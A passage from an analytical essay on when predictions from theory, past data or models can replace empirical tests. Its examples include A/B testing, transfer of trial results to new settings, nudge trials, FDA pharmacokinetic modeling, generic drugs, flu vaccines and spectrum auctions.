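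The sample may also make the models look more accurate than they are. Vivalt started with 14,103 questions but could match only 1,459 closely enough to a published result, and trials with detailed plans may be the easiest to forecast. Vivalt also compared the models with simple rules rather than with human experts who answered the same questions. Even a correct forecast of a trial does not establish what the program would do in another country or on a national scale.

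Even so, this is the best record of prediction for social programs so far, and it probably owes more to experience than to theory. A language model's training data includes the results of thousands of earlier trials. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues found that additional training on people's responses in 210 past experiments improved a model's predictions for experiments it had not been trained on. If models improve mainly in this way, they will need data from new trials, especially for kinds of programs with no close predecessor.

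Vivalt suggests running more trials where the model's forecast range is wide and the answer could change a decision. Wide ranges tended to go with larger errors, which gives this advice some support. But researchers who followed it strictly would never test forecasts with narrow ranges, so they would never find out if those forecasts had become inaccurate. They could avoid this by also testing a few of them, chosen at random.

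## What trial and error can do without theory, and where it fails

Another response to unreliable forecasts is to test everything instead. People can improve things this way without understanding them. Farmers bred better crops by saving seed from the best plants for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes.

Testing changes and keeping the best one can produce a gain even when the changes have no benefit on average. Suppose a factory tries 20 changes whose true effects average zero, with a standard deviation of one unit. A manager who picks one at random should expect no gain, but a manager who measures all 20 accurately and keeps the best should gain about 1.9 units, without knowing why it works. Measurement errors reduce the gain. If they vary as much as the true effects do, the change that looks best will appear to add about 2.6 units on average but will actually add about 1.3.

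### Popper, Manzi and Taleb

In the 1940s the philosopher Karl Popper argued against plans to remake a whole society at once. Every reform has unintended consequences, so reformers have to compare what they expected with what happened and correct their mistakes. If a government changes everything together, it cannot tell which measure caused which result. Popper therefore recommended "piecemeal" reforms, small enough for people to learn from and undo. He thought scientists should invent theories boldly and then try to refute them, but he objected to acting on a theory in a way that makes it hard to find out that it is wrong.

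In *Uncontrolled* (2012), Jim Manzi, who founded a company that helps businesses run experiments, argues that human behavior has too many interacting causes for either theory or past data to predict reliably what most new policies will do. Randomized trials can isolate an effect, but that effect may differ in another town or year. Manzi therefore wants organizations to run many cheap trials and keep repeating them.

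In *Antifragile* (2012), the writer and former options trader Nassim Taleb compares tinkering to owning a financial option, because a tinkerer who quickly drops failures and keeps successes has limited losses and potentially large gains. Suppose each attempt costs $1,000 and has a one-in-50 chance of earning $100,000. Fifty attempts cost $50,000 and earn $100,000 on average, even if the tinkerer can't predict which will succeed. But the losses have to stay small. If each attempt had a one-in-50 chance of bankrupting the tinkerer, the chance of surviving all 50 would be only 36%.

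### Most ideas fail online

Technology companies come closest to what Manzi recommends. In an *A/B test*, they show different versions of a page or program to randomly chosen users and compare what the users do. Microsoft alone runs about 100,000 A/B tests a year, according to *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026).

People often misjudge which ideas will work. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) reports that about two-thirds of the promising ideas tested at Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft failed to improve what they were meant to improve. In search engines, which years of testing had already made very good, 80% to 90% failed. Kohavi (2012) cites a similar figure from Manzi's book, which says that Google ran about 12,000 randomized experiments in 2009 and only about 10% led to changes in the business.

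Companies also underrate good ideas. Employees at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave low priority to a small change in how it displayed ad titles. The change took days to program and turned out to be worth more than $100 million a year. According to ExP, Microsoft's experimentation platform, small tested improvements have together raised Bing's revenue per search by 10% to 25% each year.

These failure rates are strong evidence that well-informed people cannot tell which of their ideas will work. They are weaker evidence against mechanistic reasoning, because many of the ideas were probably hunches. Even a success rate of 10% to 20% requires engineers who know a lot about the program and its users, since nearly all random edits to a search engine's code would break it or do nothing.

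Online tests can also mislead. In 2023 three marketing researchers reported that giving the buttons on a web page rounded corners increased clicks by 55%. Their test covered only 919 visits, so an increase of roughly half was the smallest that could have been statistically significant. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues repeated it on three much larger websites:

| Test | Size | Change in the share who clicked |
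|---|---|---|
| Original test | 919 visits | +55% |
| SeaWorld Orlando | 2.9 million users | +0.16% |
| Obs-BYGG, a Norwegian hardware chain | 2.3 million users | +0.29% |
| Obs, a Norwegian hypermarket chain | 2.0 million users | +0.73% |

None of the three new results was clearly different from zero. Before they came in, 87 people who had each worked on more than ten A/B tests predicted the effect. Their median prediction was 0.1%, and the highest was 8.2%. In this case, experience with many earlier tests was a far better guide than one small test of the change itself.

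Trial and error also has trouble identifying what works when most changes do nothing. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* analyzes 2,766 website experiments and estimates that about 70% of the effects were zero. If 700 of 1,000 changes do nothing, about 35 of them will look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. If the tests also detect 125 of the 300 real effects, there will be 160 significant results, of which 35, or 22%, are false. The paper estimates that between 18% and 25% of significant results are false.

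Companies also have to decide what to measure. If a search engine's results became slightly worse, people might search more often and see more ads, and revenue could rise for a few weeks before they started to leave. Kohavi, Tang and colleagues recommend judging changes by something a short test can measure that also reflects the company's long-term goals, such as how often people come back. This is a surrogate outcome, so choosing it requires a theory of what keeps customers. Companies can check the theory by withholding a change from some users for longer and comparing the long-term results.

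### Two million pairs of drugs

A/B tests are cheap, and at Bing the whole process took an average of 42 days, including repeats. Medical trials are slow and expensive, and there is far more to try. With 2,000 drugs, there are 2,000 × 1,999 / 2 = 1,999,000 possible pairs. Testing each pair on 200 patients would take about 400 million patients, all with the same disease. There are also about 1.3 billion possible sets of three, and different doses would add more combinations. Researchers therefore need some way to choose which combinations to test.

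Trial and error can search an enormous number of possibilities if partial success is visible. The economist Herbert Simon gave the example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who has to get all ten right at once faces 100¹⁰ combinations. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the burglar needs only about 50 tries per dial, or 500 in total. Plant breeding works for the same reason, since even a slightly better plant is worth keeping.

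Trial and error can find a drug combination when each drug helps a little by itself, because doctors can discover the effects separately and then try the drugs together. When researchers changed pairs of genes in leukemia cells, adding the separate effects also predicted most of the results. But testing drugs one at a time can miss a pair that works only in combination. Clavulanic acid kills few bacteria by itself, so such a search would have rejected it. It blocks an enzyme that some bacteria use to destroy penicillins such as amoxicillin. Researchers found it by looking for something that would block the enzyme, and doctors now often prescribe it with amoxicillin.

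Researchers can also narrow a search without theory. A learned model can rank drug pairs, or a doctor may notice that patients who happen to take two drugs are doing unusually well. Relying on theory alone can miss useful treatments, since John Cade discovered that lithium treats mania while pursuing a theory that nobody ever confirmed. A sensible research program would probably consist mostly of tests chosen for a reason, with a few chosen without one.

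### When a result does not carry over

A trial measures an effect in the people who took part, at that time and in that place. A result has *external validity* if it also holds for another population or setting. Deaton and Cartwright argue that no trial, however well run, can establish this by itself.

Their argument starts from what they call *support factors*, the other conditions a cause needs to work. A television left on can burn down a house, but only if there is also something like faulty wiring. Similarly, a treatment's effect on each person depends on that person's support factors. A trial estimates the average effect, so its result depends on how common those factors are among the participants.

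Suppose a payment for attending school raises attendance by 20 percentage points among children who live near a school and does nothing for the rest. In a region where 80% of children live near a school, a trial will find an average effect of 16 points. Where only 25% do, the same program will raise attendance by five points. A government that knows the separate effects for near and distant children can *reweight* the result by applying them to its own population. But the trial's average doesn't show that distance matters. Researchers have to suspect that it does, record how far children live from school, and have reason to think that nothing else important differs between the regions.

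Payments of this kind are among the best-studied programs in poor countries, and their effects vary a lot. Deaton and Cartwright cite 29 estimates of their effect on school attendance, ranging from −8 to +38 percentage points.

Repeating a trial does not guarantee that its result will continue to hold. Bertrand Russell described a chicken that expects food every morning because the farmer has always brought some, until the morning he wrings her neck. She needed to know why he was feeding her, because even a randomized trial of his visits would have led her to the same conclusion.

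The chicken is a good warning, but generalizing from experience is usually more reliable than that example suggests. Of the 29 estimates, 25 were positive. From that record alone, a ministry in a similar country could reasonably expect a positive effect, though it could not predict the size. Deaton and Cartwright themselves think the wide success of these payments is unsurprising, because the payments need only parents who like money, schools within reach and a government that runs the program properly. They object to assuming that results carry over without giving such a reason. A prediction from theory needs the same kind of reason, since its mechanism may not operate in the new place.

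Nutrition programs in India and Bangladesh show how a good program can fail when a support factor is missing. In Tamil Nadu, a program offered mothers and small children extra food, health care and advice, and severe malnutrition fell by at least a third among children under two. A similar program in Bangladesh had little or no detectable effect. The extra food often went to other members of the family. The program also taught mothers about nutrition, but men did the shopping, and in many homes the mother-in-law controlled the food.

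### The extrapolator's circle

One reason to expect a result to carry over is that the same mechanism operates in both places. The philosopher Daniel Steel identified a problem with this reasoning, which he calls the *extrapolator's circle*. Suppose researchers want to extend a result from rats to humans. To show that the relevant mechanisms are similar, they have to know how those mechanisms behave in humans. But if they know that, they can work out the effect in humans without the rats. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) explains this problem and uses it to criticize Steel's own solution.

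His solution is *comparative process tracing*. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the animal, step by step. Then they compare it with the human mechanism only at the stages where the two are likely to differ. They can often concentrate on the late stages, because an early difference matters only if it causes a later one.

Steel's example is aflatoxin, a poison from mold that causes far more cancer in rats than in mice. Researchers wanted to know which animal was the better guide to humans:

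1. Mice, rats and humans all begin by converting the poison into the same product.
2. Mice then neutralize this product very effectively, but rats and humans do not.
3. In rats, the product attaches to DNA and causes a particular mutation, which researchers also found in human cells in the laboratory.

Steel concludes that rats are the better guide. Howick and colleagues reply that his reasoning is still circular, because every comparison required a study of humans, which made the study of rats redundant. They also object that the human evidence on the second step came from blood samples, not from people who got cancer.

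The second complaint weakens the first. Blood samples cannot show that aflatoxin gives people cancer, so the rat experiments were not redundant. The rat experiments showed that the whole sequence ends in tumors, and the human samples showed that people resemble rats at the stage where mice differ. Steel's method therefore seems to escape the circle in this case.

Howick and colleagues' other objection, that researchers have to know which stages might differ and can miss one, is harder to answer. Researchers missed one with the antibody TGN1412, which monkeys tolerated but which nearly killed six volunteers. Comparing mechanisms can therefore give good reason to expect a result to carry over, but it doesn't make it safe to skip a careful first test.

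Mechanisms are a more reliable guide to when a trial result may not apply to a patient than to when it does. Benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65 but killed some elderly patients after it went on sale. The liver breaks the drug down, and frail old people have weaker livers, so doctors could have suspected that these patients would need a lower dose or a different drug. Aspirin helps people whose stroke came from a blocked artery but may harm those with a burst one, and doctors can use a scan to find out which kind a patient has had. One important difference between a patient and the people in the trial is enough to cast doubt on a result, but a doctor who wants to be sure the result applies has to rule out every such difference.

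Even a correct explanation of a failure may not lead to a successful fix. In Bangladesh, consultants could have advised giving the food directly to mothers and keeping it away from their husbands and mothers-in-law. Howick and colleagues point out that this might have caused resentment and even abuse, so the new plan would also have needed a test.

### Nudges in journals and in government

Results can also shrink when a program moves from researchers to governments. A *nudge*, such as a reminder or a simplified letter, tries to influence a choice without forbidding any options or changing their costs much. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudges in academic journals with all the eligible trials run by two large American government "nudge units", which covered 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the organizers wanted by 8.7 percentage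 points in the journals and 1.4 points in the nudge units.

Selective publication, rather than a failure of external validity, probably explains most of this gap. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that it accounts for about 70%, or roughly five of the 7.3 points. Researchers are less likely to write up a trial that finds nothing, and journals are less likely to publish it. The nudge units recorded every trial, including the failures.

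Small trials make this kind of selection much more damaging. An earlier version of *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos 2020) reports that the typical nudge in the journals had 484 people in its group, compared with about 10,000 in the nudge units. A trial of the smaller size could reliably detect only effects of at least 6.3 points, while one of the larger size could detect effects as small as 0.8 points.

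Suppose every nudge adds two points. About one in seven trials as imprecise as the academic ones would show a statistically significant increase, and the average effect in those trials would be 5.6 points. If journals published only these, readers would think nudges were almost three times as effective as they are. In trials the size of the government ones, nearly every result would be significant and the average would be right.

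Most of the remaining gap comes from differences between the nudges. Researchers more often spoke to people in person, while the government units mostly sent letters and emails. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much less effective a given nudge becomes when a government adopts it, but it does show how misleading a record of trials can be when people see only the successes. Forecasters in the 2020 version gave a median estimate of four points for the nudge units, perhaps because they knew the published studies. People who worked on nudges professionally gave a median of about two.

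In other cases the effect itself changes with scale. Deaton and Cartwright describe a trial in which a new way of using fertilizer increases cocoa farmers' harvests. Say the increase is 20%. A few hundred farmers cannot affect the price of cocoa, so their income also rises by 20%. If every cocoa farmer adopts the method, there is 20% more cocoa to sell. If buyers purchase only about 0.5% more for each 1% fall in the price, the price has to drop by about 31% to sell it all, and farmers' income falls by 17%.

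The trial correctly estimated the effect for a few farmers but got its sign wrong for farmers as a whole. A larger trial would not help much unless it covered most of the market. Correcting the error takes very simple economic theory, the trial's estimate of the harvest, and separate data on how buyers respond to prices. This is probably the clearest case in which relying only on the measured result would work worse than also using theory.

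### Policies nobody can try first

Some policies never get a trial. Attanasio and Blair (2018), in *Structural Modelling in Policymaking*, list several reasons: a trial may be unethical or dangerous, there may be too many versions to test, or the government may be unable to assign the policy at random, as with a new road or railway. San Francisco, for example, could not build its rail system for a randomly chosen half of its commuters and compare them with the rest. Similarly, when a country joins a currency union, there is no identical country that stayed out to compare it with.

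Popper advised making such changes smaller, but some have no useful small version. Engineers can't learn how many people would cross a bridge by building a tenth of it. Trial and error also can't do much about mistakes that appear rarely or late, such as side effects that drug trials are too small to detect.

Irreversible decisions also depend more heavily on accurate predictions, and they often offer the fewest chances to correct the theory behind them. Suppose theory gives a government policy a 70% chance of gaining 10 units and a 30% chance of losing 20. Its expected value is +1. If the true chance of success is 65%, the expected value is −0.5, and the government should not go ahead. If the government could instead notice a failure early and reverse the policy after losing only two units, the expected value would be +6.4 at 70% and +5.8 at 65%, so it should go ahead in either case.

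Sometimes no test is possible, even when predictions are unreliable. That unreliability can still be a reason to wait, to pay extra for a policy that can be reversed, or to choose the policy that would do the least harm if the theory is wrong. Officials can also test parts of a plan and look at places that have already tried something similar.

Attanasio and Blair would use trials to check structural models, as economists did with Mexico's school subsidy, and then use the models to predict the effects of untried policies. They also give an example in which researchers needed theory to know which comparison to make. When Mexico began paying poor families, some people worried that village shopkeepers would raise prices. Several studies compared average prices in villages with and without the payments and found no significant difference. Attanasio and a colleague noticed that shops charged less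 per kilo to people who bought more, and their model predicted that the payments would increase these discounts. The existing trial data showed that prices had risen for small purchases and fallen for large ones, which left the average unchanged.

### Adding a mechanism to a learned model

Researchers can also build the theory into a learned model. A purely learned model may do well on interventions like those in its data and badly on others. A model based only on a mechanism may be wrong everywhere, but it is less likely to give an absurd answer in unfamiliar conditions. Meir, Linial and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes*, combine the two. Their *hybrid model* predicts how a system changes from one moment to the next as

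change = known mechanism + learned correction,

with separate corrections for what the system would do anyway and for its response to the intervention.

They tested it on the anesthetic propofol. The mechanism was an older set of equations for how the drug moves between the blood, the muscles, fat and the brain, which other researchers had based on only 24 adults. Meir and colleagues took the age, weight and other characteristics of 12,155 real patients, but simulated the patients' responses with a newer model based on about 1,000 people. They trained the learned parts only on patients aged 60 or under who were not obese. Each model then had to choose the dose that would bring a patient's brain to the target concentration:

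| Patients | Most accurate doses | Least accurate doses |
|---|---|---|
| Like those in the training data | Purely learned model | Mechanism alone |
| Over 60 or obese | Hybrid model | Mechanism alone |
| Over 60 and obese | Hybrid model | Purely learned model |

The purely learned model performed best where it had plenty of data and worst where it was farthest from any. In a second test, on a swinging pendulum, the hybrid and the purely learned model were about equally accurate for pushes of familiar strength, but the hybrid better handled pushes of a strength outside both models' training data.

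The propofol result is encouraging for predicting the effects of new interventions, but the test was easier for the hybrid model because the simulated patients came from equations with the same basic structure as its mechanism. Real patients may differ from both sets of equations in ways nobody has described, and we can't expect the learned correction to fix the resulting errors for kinds of patients missing from its data.

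Learned climate models have a related problem, because carbon dioxide and sea temperatures have risen together. Suppose the air warms by one degree whenever the sea warms by one degree and carbon dioxide rises by 50 units. A model can fit these data perfectly by attributing all of the air's warming to the sea or all of it to carbon dioxide. If the sea then warms by one degree while carbon dioxide stays the same, the first version predicts one degree of air warming and the second predicts none. More data in which both rise together cannot show which version is right.

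Yao, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments*, deal with this by using physics only for the first step of the mechanism, the immediate effect of carbon dioxide on the atmosphere, and a learned model to predict the rest. This reduced the model's overall error by 18% to 32% when the combination of carbon dioxide and sea temperature was very different from the training data, and kept about the same accuracy under ordinary conditions. They measured those errors by comparing the predictions with climate simulations. When they applied the method to a model trained on the real historical record, its answers looked more plausible, but they could not check them against observations because nobody has observed an Earth where the seas warmed and carbon dioxide did not rise.

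## Where a prediction is accepted in place of a test

Drug regulators already let companies skip some trials in people and instead predict the results from known mechanisms and earlier measurements. Most of the skipped trials would have tested drug interactions, in which one medicine changes the level of another in the blood, as happened with terfenadine. Patients take too many combinations of medicines for a company to test a new drug with all of them, so companies calculate some of the interactions.

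### Calculating the level of a drug in the blood

The usual tool is a *physiologically based pharmacokinetic model*, or PBPK model, which represents the body as a set of organs connected by flowing blood. For each organ, a computer calculates how much of the drug the blood brings in, how much it carries away and how much the organ breaks down. A simplified equation for the liver is

V × dC/dt = Q × (Cᵢₙ − Cₒᵤₜ) − CL × Cₒᵤₜ,

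where C is the concentration in the liver, V is the liver's volume, Q is the blood flow, Cᵢₙ and Cₒᵤₜ are the concentrations in the blood entering and leaving, and CL, the *clearance*, measures how fast the liver's enzymes remove the drug. The computer solves the equations for all the organs together, in very small steps of time, which gives the concentration in the blood from hour to hour.

Companies' drug models take organ sizes and blood flows from physiology, and enzyme speeds from laboratory tests. In theory these inputs could be enough, but according to the FDA's *Impact Story*, gaps in knowledge often make the errors too large. Companies therefore adjust their models to match the results of trials of the drug.

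The model for the hair-loss drug deuruxolitinib needed a large adjustment. A patient's total exposure to a drug, meaning its concentration added up over time, is inversely proportional to the rate at which the body clears it. If one enzyme does a share f of the clearing and another medicine blocks that enzyme completely, exposure rises to 1/(1 − f) times its usual level. Laboratory tests had suggested that the enzyme CYP3A4 did about 87% of the clearing, so blocking it should have raised exposure almost eightfold. In a trial with a strong blocker, exposure rose by only 27%. The company lowered the enzyme's share to 21%, which reproduces the trial's result (1/0.79 is 1.27), and assigned most of the rest to a different enzyme. Li, Sun and Zhang (2025), in *The Evolution and Future Directions of PBPK Modeling in FDA Regulatory Review*, point out that the adjusted model does not explain why the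 laboratory figure was so far off. The FDA still used the model to advise doctors about drug combinations that nobody had tried.

In 2013, the cancer drug ibrutinib became the first for which the FDA accepted modeling in place of some trials. Its label contained 24 claims based on modeling instead of trials, according to *Innovative Approaches to Optimize Clinical Transporter Drug–Drug Interaction Studies*. Li and colleagues found that the makers of 65 of the 245 new drugs the FDA approved from 2020 to 2024 had submitted such models as important evidence. The FDA decides case by case whether a model can replace measurements in people.

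The leukemia drug asciminib shows where the agency drew the line. Loisios-Konstantinidis, Huth and colleagues (2025), in *Physiologically Based Pharmacokinetic Modeling and Simulations in Lieu of Clinical Pharmacology Studies*, describe the model that its maker, Novartis, built from laboratory work and several trials, most of them at a dose of 40 mg. The company wanted to predict interactions at higher doses. In this table, 1 means no change in exposure:

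| Effect on exposure | Model | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Of asciminib (40 mg twice a day) on the blood thinner warfarin | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| Of asciminib (200 mg twice a day) on warfarin | 4.14 | None |
| Of the antibiotic rifampicin on asciminib (40 mg) | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Of severe kidney disease on asciminib (40 mg) | 1.0 | 1.55 |
| Of the epilepsy drug phenytoin on asciminib (200 mg) | 0.62 | 0.66 |

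The match in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because Novartis had tuned the model to that same trial. The FDA nevertheless accepted the model's predictions of how asciminib affects warfarin and some other drugs, and they appear on the label. It rejected most of the exact predictions of how other drugs and organ damage affect asciminib, because the model had done badly on rifampicin and kidney disease. It also required Novartis to run another trial, with phenytoin. This time the model was nearly right, which nobody could have known from its earlier results. Loisios-Konstantinidis and colleagues, who all worked for Novartis, estimate that the model replaced at least ten studies.

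PBPK models are less reliable when a drug interferes with *transporters*, the proteins that carry other drugs into and out of cells. One model predicted that the gout drug probenecid would raise exposure to the liver drug seladelpar by 4%, but in a trial exposure doubled. Newer models may do better. *Coproporphyrin I PBPK model in the open systems pharmacology suite* reports that one model of transporter interactions predicted 27 of 30 changes in exposure within a factor of two.

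These calculations predict how much of a drug will be in the blood, not whether it helps anyone. Trials of the drug itself have already shown roughly what those amounts do to patients.

### Generic drugs, flu vaccines and rare mutations

The makers of generic drugs also rely on blood levels instead of repeating the trials that showed the brand works. They usually give both versions to a few dozen healthy volunteers at different times and compare the total exposure and the peak concentration. The generic is *bioequivalent* if the 90% confidence interval for the generic-to-brand ratio of each measure lies between 0.80 and 1.25. A generic with an estimated ratio of 0.88 and an interval of 0.78 to 0.99 would fail, so the real differences tend to be much smaller than 20%. When Barbara Davit and her colleagues at the FDA reviewed 2,070 of these studies, the average difference was about 4%.

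The prediction here is that the same molecule at the same concentration will have the same effect, which is about as reliable as any prediction in medicine. This prediction is harder to use when the drug doesn't reach its target through the blood. Chiu, Racz and colleagues (2023), in *New science, drug regulation, and emergent public health issues*, explain that a steroid implant for the eye had no generic versions, largely because researchers could not easily measure the drug's concentration inside the eye.

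In 2006 the FDA approved a generic 300 mg slow-release tablet of the antidepressant bupropion without a study of that dose, which might have caused seizures in volunteers. It relied instead on a study of the 150 mg version and assumed that the two strengths would release the drug in the same way. Some patients who switched to the generic complained that their depression had come back. The FDA later ran its own study of the 300 mg tablet, found that it produced a peak blood concentration only about three-quarters of the brand's, and had it taken off the market in 2012.

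Regulators accept new strains in a licensed influenza vaccine without a new efficacy trial. The viruses mutate, so manufacturers change the strains almost every year. In February, the World Health Organization recommends strains for the next northern winter, and production takes about six months. A trial that counted flu cases would finish after the winter was over. Regulators therefore rely on earlier trials with other strains, which also showed that people with more antibodies are less likely to get sick. A vaccine made by a new method still needs its own large trial.

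The vaccine's benefit varies widely, mostly because nobody can be sure in February which viruses will spread in December. American researchers estimate it every winter by comparing vaccination rates in patients with flu and patients who have similar symptoms but not flu. Their estimates have ranged from about 10% to about 60% fewer cases. In 2014–15, when the main virus had changed after the experts chose the strains, the estimate was 19%. Researchers can also use these estimates to identify a component that works poorly. In 2016 American officials stopped recommending a nasal spray vaccine after it had protected children poorly against one type of flu. The manufacturer replaced that strain, and officials recommended the spray again two years later.

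The FDA has accepted laboratory results as evidence that a drug will help patients in whom it has not been tested. In cystic fibrosis, mutations damage a channel that lets chloride out of cells, and the drug ivacaftor helps some of the damaged channels open. Some mutations are too rare to recruit enough patients for a trial, so researchers put each mutation into laboratory cells and measured whether ivacaftor increased the flow of chloride. In 2017 the FDA extended the approval to patients with mutations that responded. According to Chiu and colleagues, this gave about 1,500 more people access to the drug. Earlier trials had shown that ivacaftor helps people with other mutations, and that it does little by itself for people with the most common one, which also barely responds in cells. Doctors can check the prediction in each new patient within weeks by measuring the salt in their sweat.

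### The FDA's plan to use fewer animals

In April 2025 the FDA announced a broader change in its *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies*. The agency wants companies to replace many animal studies with human cells, organ chips and computer models, and eventually to make animal studies the exception. This is a different kind of substitution, because an animal study is itself only a way of predicting what will happen in people. A company that uses human cells instead is replacing one prediction with another, and it still has to run trials in people afterward.

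The plan starts with antibody drugs. A typical program uses 144 monkeys, which can cost $50,000 each, or about $7 million in total. In December 2025 the FDA proposed that companies could often shorten or skip the six-month monkey studies. The proposal relies on *weight of evidence*, meaning reviewers consider everything already known about the drug and its target, including results from shorter studies.

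The FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026), a report on the plan's first year, lists every goal as achieved or exceeded, which is generous. NAVS's *Crossroads2029 Progress Report* (2026) notes that the antibody guidance was still a draft. The general principles for judging new methods, which followed in March 2026, were also a draft. The first AI tool the agency qualified reads liver biopsies from patients in trials, so it does not replace an animal study. Experts quoted in Fierce Biotech's *FDA celebrates progress to end animal testing* thought much work remained.

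The report's main argument is also weaker than it sounds. It rests on the fact that over 90% of drugs that appear safe in animals never win approval, but many of those drugs fail because they don't help patients. Safety studies in monkeys aren't meant to detect that, and safety tests on human cells wouldn't detect it either.

In September 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a rule that replaces the term "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" in its regulations. The rule doesn't ban animal studies or change how much evidence a company needs. According to Rise for Animals' *FDA Wants to Drop “Animal” from Its Rules. Let’s Lock It In* (2026), the public can comment until December 7, serious objections would force the agency to withdraw the rule, and it cannot take effect before February 2027. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FDA Modernization Act 3.0* (2026) would require such a change by law, but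 the House and Senate have passed different versions and have not yet agreed on one.

Rise for Animals, which campaigns against animal research, calls it a double standard that new methods must be validated when animal tests never were. The objection is fair, because an animal test that finds no harm is weak evidence against most kinds of harm in people. It justifies scoring both methods on the same drugs, but not accepting the new ones with less evidence. The best-known test of liver chips covered only 27 drugs.

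### An auction designed from theory

Economists had a chance to design a whole market in 1993, when Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to auction licenses to use radio frequencies. Licenses can be worth more together than separately, which makes them difficult to auction. Suppose a phone company would pay $2 million for a license in either of two neighboring regions but $10 million for both. If the government sells the licenses one after the other, the company has to bid on the first without knowing whether it will win the second.

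Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee proposed that the FCC sell all the spectrum licenses at the same time, in rounds, until nobody raised a bid. They also expected from theory that bidders would prefer to wait and watch the others, so they added a rule that companies that stopped bidding would lose the right to bid later. No theorem covered the auction with all its rules, so the economist Charles Plott ran small versions in his laboratory, where students bid for real money. The results helped persuade the FCC that the design would work.

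The FCC then started with a fairly small sale of paging licenses in July 1994 and sold the much more valuable mobile phone licenses later. The first sale raised $617 million, and five nearly identical licenses sold for $80 million each, as should happen in a well-functioning market.

Bidders soon found a weakness that the designers had missed. In one auction, U.S. West was competing with McLeod for license number 378, in Rochester, Minnesota. U.S. West began bidding amounts such as $313,378 on licenses in Iowa that McLeod had been winning. McLeod could take the last three digits as a threat, and it stopped bidding for Rochester. The FCC later made bidders choose from a list of amounts, so they could no longer hide messages in the numbers.

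In 1990, New Zealand sold radio spectrum licenses through a type of auction that theorists liked, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. In theory, this encourages everyone to bid what a license is worth to them. But some licenses attracted few serious bidders and the government had set no minimum price, so one company that bid NZ$100,000 paid NZ$6. The theory was correct about how people should bid, but it did not imply that the auction would raise much money without competition. A small trial sale might have shown the government that it needed a minimum price.

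### When a prediction can stand in for a test

In most of these cases, the extrapolation from something already tested is small. A generic has the same active ingredient as the original drug but a different manufacturer, and a new flu vaccine is last year's vaccine with different strains. The case for semaglutide in Alzheimer's disease required a much larger extrapolation, from diabetes and inflammation to memory. But the size of an extrapolation isn't always obvious. Doubling the dose of bupropion probably looked like a very small change, but the larger tablet released the drug differently.

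People also need to know how the quantity they predict relates to the outcome they care about. Trials have linked the level of a drug in the blood to its benefits and harms, so a calculated level is useful to a doctor. Nobody had established such a link for the extra heartbeats that flecainide suppressed.

A plausible mechanism is still not enough to replace a test without a record of how similar predictions turned out. Predictions about generic drugs are backed by thousands of comparisons. Companies have also kept careful records for theories about new drug targets, but most of those drugs fail in Phase II, which is a strong reason to keep testing them.

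Finally, someone has to be able to notice and correct a mistake. The FCC could change its rules before the next auction, and a doctor who starts a patient on ivacaftor can stop if the patient doesn't improve. Mistakes are much harder to notice when the harm looks like the disease. Depression often returns even on a good antidepressant, which helps explain why the faulty bupropion tablet stayed on sale for almost six years.

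A prediction does not have to do equally well on all of these to be accepted, because the decision depends on how the risk of being wrong compares with the burden of testing. Flu vaccines have had mediocre results in some winters, but a poor match to the circulating strains does little harm, and waiting for a trial would mean having no updated vaccine.

### How much a test is worth

Suppose a new treatment gains 20 units if it works and loses 100 if it fails, and a conclusive test uses up 3. If the prediction that it will work is right with probability p, using the treatment without a test is worth 20p − 100(1 − p) on average. Testing first is worth 20p − 3 on average, because the test prevents the loss of 100.

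| Reliability of the prediction | Use it untested | Test first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −88 | −1 | Drop the idea |
| 50% | −40 | 7 | Test |
| 90% | 8 | 15 | Test |
| 97% | 16.4 | 16.4 | Either |
| 99% | 18.8 | 16.8 | Use it untested |

At 90%, the prediction justifies using the treatment if no test is possible, but testing first is worth almost twice as much. At 99%, the test costs more than it is worth. In general, a conclusive test is worth running when the chance of failure times the cost of failure is greater than the cost of the test, which here means a chance of failure above 3%.

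Delay makes testing less attractive. If patients lose half the benefit while they wait for the result, testing first is worth 10p − 3, where p is the prediction's reliability. At 90% reliability that is 6, so using the treatment at once is better, at 8. If patients lose only a quarter of the benefit, testing first is still better, at 10.5. If a flu trial ended in spring, patients would lose the entire benefit for that winter.

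Tests also make mistakes. Suppose the test passes 90% of treatments that work and 10% of those that fail. If the prediction is 90% reliable, testing first is worth 12.2, less than the 15 from a conclusive test but more than the 8 from using the treatment untested. If the prediction is 95% reliable, testing first is worth 13.6, slightly less than the 14 from using the treatment untested, although a conclusive test would be worth 16.

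Catching failures early changes the answer more than either of these. If doctors can stop a failing treatment after losing 10 units instead of 100, using it untested is worth 17 units at 90% reliability, and a conclusive test is worth running only when reliability is below 70%. This is why the same quality of evidence might be enough for a dose that doctors can adjust next week but not for a drug that may cause heart attacks years later.

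The prediction's reliability is the hardest number to get. An expert who feels 99% sure may be right only 90% of the time, and in this example that difference reverses the decision. By the same 3/n rule that applies to rare side effects, a regulator would need to see about 100 similar predictions without a failure to be reasonably confident that the failure rate is below 3%.
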